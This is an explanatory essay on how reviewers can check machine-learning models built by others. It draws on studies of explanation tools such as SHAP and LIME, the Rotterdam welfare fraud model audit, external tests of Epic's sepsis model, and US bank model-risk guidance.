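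The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can quickly find such an answer in a clear plot. The interactive tools did not solve the problem, since participants found them tiring and did not spend longer on the questions. GAM users no longer had a significant advantage over SHAP users. More experienced participants were only slightly less likely to accept wrong answers that looked right on the plot.

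This result does not prove that reviewers should avoid explanations. The group without a tool could open hints containing code for ranking the inputs, and the hint for one question included a ready-made local explanation. These participants also read more documentation and wrote more code of their own. The experiment compares people who received finished plots with people who had to do more work to get some of the same information. The extra work or the extra time may explain the higher scores. The results also come from five questions that took most people only a few minutes.

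In this experiment, people who felt surer of their answers tended to be less accurate. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, those who felt surer that they understood the plots were more accurate. This is probably because the survey asked people to read facts off a plot, such as which input ranked third, whereas the experiment asked them to draw conclusions about the data and model. A reviewer who is rightly confident about reading a plot can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

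Some newer tools add a chatbot that puts the explanation into words. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) reports a trial of such a tool in which ten of the 13 users thought the chatbot easy to use, but seven did not use the explanation plots or did not find them useful. Technical faults in some of the plots may be part of the reason. The ease-of-use result is weak reassurance, because in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment the participants who rated their tools most usable also put in the least effort.

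### When two methods disagree

A reviewer might try to catch a bad explanation by running a second method. LIME, one of the most common methods, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as the explanation. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Disagreements bothered them most when methods picked different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently or differed on whether an input pushed the prediction up or down. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the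 same refused loan disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards refusal or against it.

The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, but two gradient methods produced almost unrelated rankings of single pixels.

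*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports SHAP and LIME results for a credit model. The two tools' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but in a different order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A rejected applicant who asked for the main reason could get a different answer depending on which tool the lender used.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. In the model that requires both a job and a guarantor, the job is worth 5 under the Shapley rule and 10 when measured by the effect of removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity. It advises checking first that they explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way, then that they treat the remaining inputs alike. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau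 and colleagues that no method can satisfy a few intuitively desirable properties all at once, so some disagreement would remain even if the software had no errors.

Small choices in preparing the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and replaced exact values of one input with bands, as a lender might record income in ranges. The predicted category changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases, but in up to 94 per cent of cases the category stayed the same while the SHAP scores changed a great deal. The scores changed mainly in size, not in which input ranked first. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations differed no more between banded and exact values than between two runs on identical data, so part of what a reviewer sees in one LIME plot is chance.

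Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, to choose between explanations that disagreed. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and almost another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants had come across such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation followed the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules or no method, appears to be based on 12 of these 14 people.

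Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially risky for a reviewer, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. If one method had shown asthma lowering the risk of death from pneumonia and another had not, a reviewer relying on intuition would have favoured the explanation that hid the problem.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing disagreement between explanation methods by making their agreement part of the model's training objective. The resulting explanations may be easier to use, but a reviewer could no longer treat agreement as independent support for them, because the builders had trained the model to produce it.

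### Looking for a fault nobody has mentioned

Explanation tools have exposed real faults. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But a reviewer usually does not know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag identifying the hospital.

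The researchers built such models deliberately, for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images in one category, so that the model could learn to recognise the mark instead of the object. To check whether it had, they added the mark to images that the model had placed in other categories and counted how many moved to the marked category. They called a model faulty if more than 85 per cent moved, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

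The researchers then tried several methods that produce heat maps, in which bright areas are supposed to show the parts of an image that influenced the model. When an image contained the tag, the heat maps from faulty models highlighted it, so someone who suspected the tag could confirm the suspicion by choosing images that contained it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

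The heat maps also raised false alarms. The researchers measured how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, and the sound model's scored between 0.73 and 0.81. The maps therefore highlighted the tag about as strongly for the model that ignored it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations reflect how prominent a feature is in the input, not how useful it is for the task. A reviewer might therefore reject a sound model because its heat map highlighted a conspicuous logo.

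Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heat maps could not reliably reveal the fault when the images contained no tag. Their figures support a slightly more favourable conclusion. For three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and sound models were only weakly to moderately similar, so the training had changed something in the maps. But a reviewer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare with, and even with one, a difference between the maps would not show that the tag caused it.

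Two hundred people then judged whether to recommend dog classifiers, some of which were faulty. About half of the people had trained a model before. They saw heat maps, scores for named concepts such as stripes, the training images that a method ranked as most influential for the prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers told some participants about possible faults and left the others to find them.

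Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty models. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. Concept scores require someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand. Lee and colleagues point out a related limit in models built around expert-chosen concepts, which often do not transfer to another task or even another dataset.

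These experiments used neural networks and images, and may not predict how well SHAP finds faults in a table of loans. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded to them with a new way to score explanation methods, and concluded that some may detect faults the user does not know about. However, its scores measure what the explanations contain rather than what people notice in them, and people in the census studies overlooked faults plainly visible on their plots. The evidence so far supports using explanations to check a particular suspicion, but gives a reviewer little reason to approve a model because its explanations look normal.

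### Testing the tool and the person using it

Reviewers can find out whether they would notice a fault by having a colleague plant one. Adebayo and colleagues' design adapts easily to loans. The colleague adds a column of meaningless codes to a copy of the training data and gives the code 7 only to borrowers who repaid. The colleague then trains one model on this copy and another on a copy with random codes, and checks that the first model relies on the fault. If changing the code to 7 turns 180 of 200 refusals into approvals, the switch rate is 90 per cent, above the researchers' threshold. The same change should affect few applicants in the second model.

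The reviewer then examines explanations of both models without knowing which is which, and writes down any fault they see. If they miss the planted fault, a normal-looking explanation of the real model offers little reassurance. If they report the same fault in both models, they are raising false alarms. The colleague should prepare several pairs, because a reviewer who guessed would identify the faulty model in a single pair half the time, but would get five pairs right only once in 32 attempts. Since an odd code is fairly easy to spot, later pairs should contain the faults that most practitioners missed in the census study, such as missing ages replaced by the average or one category recorded under three names.

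A quicker check uses false plots, as the survey did. The colleague prints the real ranking of inputs and a copy with the input names shuffled, then asks the reviewer to explain both. If the two explanations are equally convincing, the reviewer's explanation of the real ranking is not evidence that the model is sensible.

Before using any plot, the reviewer should write down what its axis measures, in what units and compared with which group of people. If they can't, as most of the survey's participants couldn't, they should go back to the tool's documentation. They should then rerun the explanation with a different random seed and another reasonable comparison group, and add together the scores of inputs that carry the same information. If a conclusion changes under any of these steps, it depends on the tool's settings as well as the model.

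Finally, the reviewer should use the explanation to predict the model's output, then test the prediction. If SHAP attributes the largest share of a refusal to a missed payment, the reviewer can write down whether they expect the same applicant to be approved without it, then run the model on the altered application. A wrong prediction may mean that inputs act together, as the job and the guarantor do, and the reviewer can look for the other input by changing two inputs at once.

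## Testing the model with chosen inputs

In a behaviour test, such as running a model on an altered application, the reviewer chooses the inputs and compares the outputs without relying on how the model works inside. The output shows directly what the model does with that case, whereas a SHAP score can be misread. However, a test covers only the cases someone thought to run. A welfare fraud model from Rotterdam shows how much such tests can reveal, because the people who tested it had nearly everything a colleague would hand over.

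### Nearly two years to get the files

In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model that Rotterdam had used since 2017 to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They had contacted dozens of cities, and Rotterdam disclosed the most. Its first reply contained the training code, a list of the input variables with their importance, evaluations of the model's performance and the handbook for the city's data scientists. Documents describing the variables came later. The process took nearly two years.

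The city's first reply did not include the trained model, and the journalists spent a year arguing for it. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) explains that without this file they could not work out how the model scored different groups, even though they had the code. The city feared that fraudsters would use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that people can hardly change most of the inputs, especially age, which was the most important one. At one point the city offered artificial data for training a similar model, but that would have been a poor substitute because retrained models can differ a lot from one another. The city agreed to hand over the real file in autumn 2022, after an appeal hearing.

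Rotterdam refused to release the training data but disclosed them by mistake. It sent the journalists a web page of charts, and the page's code contained the rows of data behind them. The rows had no names, phone numbers or outcome labels. Without the labels, the journalists could not see which people investigators had found to be breaking the rules.

The model takes 315 inputs and has 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person reaches one ending in each tree, and the model adds up the values at those endings and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. The model has at most 4,500 questions, few enough to print, but a person's score depends on all 500 trees. The city ranked about 30,000 recipients by score each year and referred people in the top 10 per cent for investigation.

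Some faults were visible only in how the inputs were prepared. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Where caseworkers could write a general comment, the system recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Testing only the trained model would have shown the effect of changing 0 to 1, but not what the 1 stood for.

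### Changing one characteristic for everyone

The journalists first compared people as they were, for example the men and the women in the training data. This raw comparison shows who gets high scores, but men and women may also differ in age, language or family life. To isolate one characteristic, Lighthouse Reports ran a controlled comparison:

1. Score the original records and find the score that only the top 10 per cent exceed.
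2. Make two copies of the records. Set gender to "man" for everyone in one copy and to "woman" for everyone in the other, and leave the rest of the record alone.
3. Run both copies through the model.
4. Compare the shares of people above the threshold in the two copies.

Each person is their own comparison, so only the changed input can cause a difference between the copies. The journalists also tried other thresholds and got similar results. They repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the training data.

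| Characteristic | Raw comparison | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Had not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to exceed the threshold | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days ago |
| Age | Older people had lower scores | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
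| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times the overall rate above the threshold | 1.09 times the overall rate, with one child |

The gender effect was larger in the controlled comparison because other differences between men and women partly offset it in the raw one. Suppose the model adds 0.02 to a woman's score and 0.05 to the score of anyone who struggles with Dutch, and that 30 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men struggle. Language then adds an average of 0.015 to the women's scores and 0.025 to the men's, so the raw gap is 0.02 + 0.015 − 0.025 = 0.01, half the effect of gender itself. Lighthouse Reports suggested better Dutch among women as one possible explanation but did not establish it. In the raw comparison of the artificial records, men were slightly more likely than women to exceed the threshold, although women still scored higher when only gender was changed.

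With parenthood, the other differences widened the gap. About 17 per cent of parents exceeded a threshold that 10 per cent of everyone exceeded, but changing the input so that everyone had one child raised the share only to 10.9 per cent. Much of the raw gap came from things that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. A critic could correctly quote the 17 per cent figure, which describes the burden on parents, while a city defending the model could correctly quote the 10.9 per cent figure, which describes how the model uses the input. A reviewer needs both, because a model can burden a group heavily without using that group's defining characteristic at all.

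Controlled comparisons can also mislead when inputs are related. About 20 of Rotterdam's inputs concerned language, so changing only one to indicate poor Dutch leaves the others describing a fluent speaker. When the journalists changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch. Some changes also produce impossible records, such as a parent with no children. The journalists found more than 130 dependencies between inputs, mostly by reading the city's code, and changed the linked inputs together. Even so, some of the altered records may have described very unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

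The results also depend on which values are tested. For the number of days at an address, the journalists tried 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A decision tree compares a value with an exact cutoff, so the score could rise at 200 days and fall again at 900 without affecting any of these five results. A reviewer who has the trained model can avoid this by listing every cutoff the trees use for an input and testing one value in each range the cutoffs create. For a given person, these tests cover every value the input could take.

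Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Since an input's effect can differ between branches of a tree, being male can raise one person's score and lower another's. If a change adds 0.05 to half the scores and subtracts 0.05 from the others, the average stays the same. The two copies contain two scores for each person, so the reviewer can count how many people cross the threshold in each direction.

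### What full access did not settle

Without outcome labels, the journalists could show that the model gave women higher scores than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. They asked the city for this information, and it declined. Versluis (2025) later had the same problem in a bachelor's thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, which used the published Rotterdam materials to try ways of reducing bias. Without verified cases of fraud, Versluis could measure how often certain groups appeared among the highest scores but not how accurate the scores were. For Amsterdam's later welfare model, Lighthouse Reports obtained counts of correct and incorrect predictions by group.

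The missing labels would have been of limited use. They existed only for people whom the city had already investigated, some at random, some after anonymous tips and some because it was checking a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. If investigators had mostly picked men at random and women after tips, the data would have shown more fraud among women even if both groups broke the rules equally often. The "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes on forms. About half the people in the training data had this label, compared with about 21 per cent of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The random group would have been the best for checking accuracy, but nothing in the files identified its members.

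In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If random selection finds 21 violations in 100 investigations, the model might find about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". The evaluation suggests that the model has a small real advantage, but it doesn't show which groups were needlessly investigated.

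One important input was a person's language, which the model recorded as a number, with codes for 265 languages. Half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what 0 meant. These people were over-represented among the high scores. A tree can separate them from everyone else with a single test of whether the code is above zero, so the journalists could measure the code's effect without knowing what it meant. It might stand for a missing entry, an old version of the form or a particular group of people. Nobody in Rotterdam could say which, because that would take someone who remembered how the database was created.

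The city's code also included a script for checking whether the model selected people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had never run it. The city told the journalists that it had run similar tests, which found some groups over-represented, and that it had changed the selection of inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. A reviewer might well assume that a team has run a check included in its code, so the reviewer should ask for the check's dated results.

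The journalists found another weakness by counting the training records. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, compared with about 6.93 per cent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. A representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score. If 26 of those 52 had broken a rule, the true rate of rule-breaking among young recipients could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent, even if the city had chosen the 52 at random.

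A controlled test cannot reveal this problem. Setting everyone's age to 25 produces 12,707 test records and a very precise measurement of how the model scores them, but the model still learned about young people from 52 cases. Most of the test records also describe older people whose age has been changed, and their work histories and family lives may be unlike those of real 25-year-olds. Before treating a result as evidence about a group, the reviewer should check how many real training cases came from that group.

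### More combinations than anyone can run

Changing inputs one at a time does not show how they act together. If each of the 315 inputs could only be yes or no, there would be 2³¹⁵, or about 7 × 10⁹⁴, combinations. A computer scoring a billion per second would need about 2 × 10⁷⁸ years to get through them. Dependencies between the inputs rule out many of these combinations, but inputs such as age and days at an address have far more than two values, so the true number is also too large to test exhaustively.

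To deal with this, the journalists interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations and built profiles that combined their characteristics with ones that had raised scores in the earlier tests. WIRED's article follows a typical 30-year-old man who ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where people above about 27,000 risked investigation. Each row of the table adds one more change to his profile.

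| Change | Places moved | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

No single step takes this person past 27,000, but the four together do. The size of each step depends on the changes made before it. The average penalty for being a woman, for instance, was 0.022 for people without children and 0.018 for people with them. The places are estimates, because the journalists did not have the city's full list and generated 30,000 scores from the mean and spread the city gave them.

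In the most extreme comparison, the journalists gave everyone in one copy of the data the characteristics of a migrant mother and everyone in another copy those of a single Dutch man. The mothers were more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold. This is good evidence that disadvantages add up in the model, but the gap is not typical of the difference between two recipients, because the journalists built the profile from characteristics they already expected to raise the score. A combination that nobody suspected could have an equally large effect and remain untested.

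A reviewer with the trained model can search more systematically. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and testing four settings of each pair on all 12,707 people would take about 2.5 billion runs, which is heavy but feasible computation. Reading the trees reduces the number of pairs to test, because two inputs can change each other's effect on the total only if they appear in the same tree. The nine questions in a tree involve at most 36 pairs, so 500 trees contain at most 18,000. Testing every larger set soon becomes impossible, since there are about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose nine inputs from 315. The reviewer can test the sets of inputs that occur together in individual trees, but any combination of small effects from different trees may still put someone over the threshold.

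### What a test without failures supports

No reviewer can run every combination of inputs, so the usual alternative is to test a sample and draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose the lender's reviewer tests the model on 3,000 independent cases drawn at random from real applications, knows what the model should do with each, and finds no failures. If the model failed in a proportion *p* of such cases, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent and lower when *p* is higher. The reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent.

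The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With 300 clean cases it is about 1 per cent, and with 30,000 it is about 0.01 per cent. A failure rate below the limit can still cause a good deal of harm. In a city that scores 30,000 people a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 30 failures a year.

Before testing, the reviewer has to define what counts as a failure. Any model that predicts repayment or fraud will be wrong about some individuals, so nobody should expect 3,000 correct predictions in a row. A run without failures is realistic for a narrower requirement, for example that the model never approves an applicant below the legal age, or that its decision never depends on the order in which someone fills in the form. For ordinary prediction errors, the reviewer estimates the error rate from cases with known outcomes and reports its margin of error.

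The limit applies to the whole sample and may be much weaker for a group within it. If 3,000 cases have the same age mix as Rotterdam's welfare recipients, about 208 concern people under 27, and finding no failures limits the failure rate for that group to about 1.4 per cent. If the cases have the same age mix as the training data, only about 12 concern people under 27, and the limit for that group is about 22 per cent. The limit for the whole sample is 0.1 per cent either way.

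The cases also need to be independent. A reviewer who makes 30 altered copies of each of 100 applications has 3,000 rows, but from only 100 people. If the copies of one application nearly always pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to 100 cases, for which the limit is about 3 per cent. Cases that the reviewer invents to provoke failures are very useful for finding them, but they are not a random sample, so their results don't give a failure rate for real use.

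If the reviewer finds a failure and the builders retrain the model to remove it, the reviewer needs a fresh sample to test the new model. The old 3,000 cases can no longer support the same conclusion, because the builders may have fixed exactly what those cases exposed.

A test that finds no errors is also weak evidence about inputs unlike those in the sample, because the calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. That assumption fails, even if the code is unchanged, when a lender starts advertising to students or a hospital buys a model tested elsewhere.

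### A hospital checks Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021. They were in nearly the opposite position to the journalists in Rotterdam, because the model was proprietary but the hospital's records showed which patients developed sepsis.

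Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the model did much worse than Epic's information sheet indicated. According to Tech Brew (2021), Epic's figure for how often the model was correct was 76 per cent, and the hospital's was 63 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the study used data from nearly 30,000 patients and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The model still raised alerts for one in five hospitalised patients, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

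The published figures, including the 63 per cent, are almost certainly values of the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct alerts against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect model 100. The 63 per cent cannot be the share of patients classified correctly. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, close to the rate in later Michigan data. A model that misses two-thirds of them and raises 200 alerts catches 20 cases and gives 180 false alarms. It correctly classifies those 20 patients and the 760 without sepsis who triggered no alert, which is 78 per cent of the total. A model that never raised an alert would classify 94 per cent correctly.

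The two figures differ largely because Epic and the hospital defined a correct answer differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this first version also used antibiotics as an input. That version was a form of logistic regression, so a reviewer with a list of its inputs could have spotted the problem before testing anything.

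In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the study whom staff might otherwise have missed. It also pointed out that hospitals can choose a threshold that catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. A hospital has to weigh those 183 patients against the false alarms. But changing the threshold does not answer the main criticism, because the AUC already takes every threshold into account.

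Michigan's figure does not hold for every hospital either. A later study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUC values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other tools also generally scored lower in outside tests than in Epic's own.

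Epic released a second version in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted it. The new version uses decision trees and an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

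Hospitals still could not rely on one another's results. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients who crossed the threshold had sepsis. The AUC also left out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

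The definition of sepsis also continued to affect the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions they used. With the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because in two-thirds of the visits the emergency department sent the patient home, and a model can easily score most of those patients lower than the seriously ill. A hospital that wanted alerts for its wards would learn more from the figure for admitted patients.

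Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so staff did not see the scores it gave patients. Staff at the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied were already receiving alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have helped make the model's predictions come true. The number of sepsis cases did not rise after the new version came in, which suggests that any such effect was small. A silent run avoids this problem, and a reviewer can do one with a colleague's model by recording its outputs on new cases for a few months before anyone acts on them.

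## What banking guidance and European law ask for

Controlled comparisons, clean samples and silent runs give a reviewer a lot of evidence about a model, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough. US bank supervisors have published guidance for people who review models they did not build. European law gives rights to people affected by a model's decisions, who need a different kind of explanation from the one a reviewer needs.

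### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise US banks. For 15 years their main text on model risk was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and the organisation of model review. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

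Both texts rely on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. In the 2011 version, this depended on incentives, competence and influence. At the lender, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives. One who knows lending but has never worked with neural networks lacks competence, and one whose objections the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. A reviewer with the wrong incentives or too little influence could therefore understand a model perfectly and still fail to provide effective challenge.

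According to the 2011 guidance (FDIC 2024 copy), a model's developer is an important source of information, but a bank should not treat the developer as objective or rely on the developer alone. Users may also object to a model, but mostly when it hurts their own results. A loan officer paid by commission is unlikely to complain about a model that approves too many loans.

In the 2026 version, a reviewer needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Orrick sees less emphasis on independence, because the new text makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The change is smaller than this suggests, because in 2011 the agencies already told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work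 critically. But the agencies did remove the passages on separate reporting lines, on pay tied to the quality of validation and on explicit authority to challenge developers, so a junior data scientist reviewing a senior colleague's model can no longer cite them.

### The three parts of validation

Validation means assessing, before and during use, whether a model is sound and performs as intended. Both texts divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

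To assess conceptual soundness, the reviewer examines why the developers chose their method, inputs and data, and reviews the tests they ran. The 2011 guidance recommended making small changes to the inputs, trying extreme values, and changing several inputs at once to expose unexpected interactions. The last test would reveal a model that counts a permanent job in an applicant's favour only when the applicant also has a guarantor.

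Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period not used to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 5 per cent of 1,000 approved borrowers, or 50, will default. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The number of defaults should then fall between about 36 and 64 in 95 per cent of such groups.

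If 80 borrowers default, the reviewer has to find out why. The 2011 guidance listed three possibilities: the model leaves out something important, it has the wrong form (for example, it ignores an interaction), or the difference is due to chance. Chance is more plausible than the calculation suggests, because a recession can make many borrowers default together, which widens the normal range.

Under the 2011 guidance, a good score on held-out cases could not replace back-testing. The lender's held-out loans may come from the same years as its training loans, in which case they can't show how well the model works in later conditions. Since loans take years to repay, the guidance also recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. For example, the lender could count missed first payments.

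Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. The 2011 guidance told banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff set aside the model's output. If loan officers reverse 200 of 1,000 decisions and are usually right, the model probably needs rebuilding. The guidance also told banks to compare the model with a benchmark, such as another model or outside data. Agreement counted in the model's favour, but the guidance warned against relying on it too much. The warning was sensible because two models trained on similar data can share the same fault.

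The 2026 text keeps all three parts but describes them in much less detail. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the new text leaves the frequency to the bank. The new text also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime. The 2011 guidance made a similar allowance when data were too scarce to validate a model first. Under both versions, then, a bank may use a model that its reviewers do not yet fully understand, provided it knows what is missing and takes precautions.

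### The documentation standard that disappeared

The 2011 guidance said documentation should be detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. Someone who receives a colleague's model is in almost exactly that position. The agencies noted that people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give those people incentives to do it.

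SR 26-2 does not include that standard, so a bank that follows it no longer has to ask whether a newcomer could understand its documentation. The bank will still write a good deal down. The short paragraph on documentation says that adequate records can help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair models. Elsewhere, SR 26-2 describes validation as including a record of the main design choices and assumptions, and says a bank's list of models should contain enough information to understand the models' risks.

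This is a loss because the old standard was easy to test. A bank could give the file to a data scientist who had never seen the model and ask how it worked. Checking that each section contains some text is a much weaker test, as the public model cards show. But the old standard covered only how a model operates in general. A clear description of how 500 decision trees add up to a score might have met it, even if nobody could explain why one applicant scored higher than another. The wording also doesn't show how many banks met the standard.

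The agencies also changed how a reviewer may assess conceptual soundness. The 2026 text suggests that, for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. This is realistic, because an economist can defend the claim that a missed payment signals risk, but no comparable theory exists for the particular cutoffs in the 500 trees of Rotterdam's welfare model.

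The text does not define an interpretability measure or set a standard for a good one, so a bank could put a SHAP ranking in the file and do nothing more. Most practitioners in the census experiments missed faults that were visible in their plots, so a ranking is poor evidence that a model is sound unless someone has tested the conclusions drawn from it. Benchmarking also has a weakness, and the new text omits the earlier warning about false comfort.

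### Which banks and models the guidance covers

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

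The lender's points model is hard to place on either side of this boundary. If the builders derived the points statistically from past loans, the model has a statistical basis, although five additions are hardly complex. If a manager chose the same points from experience, the system looks more like a set of fixed rules and may fall outside the guidance, even though it would approve and refuse exactly the same people. A reviewer might have to ask the builders where the points came from to know whether the guidance applies.

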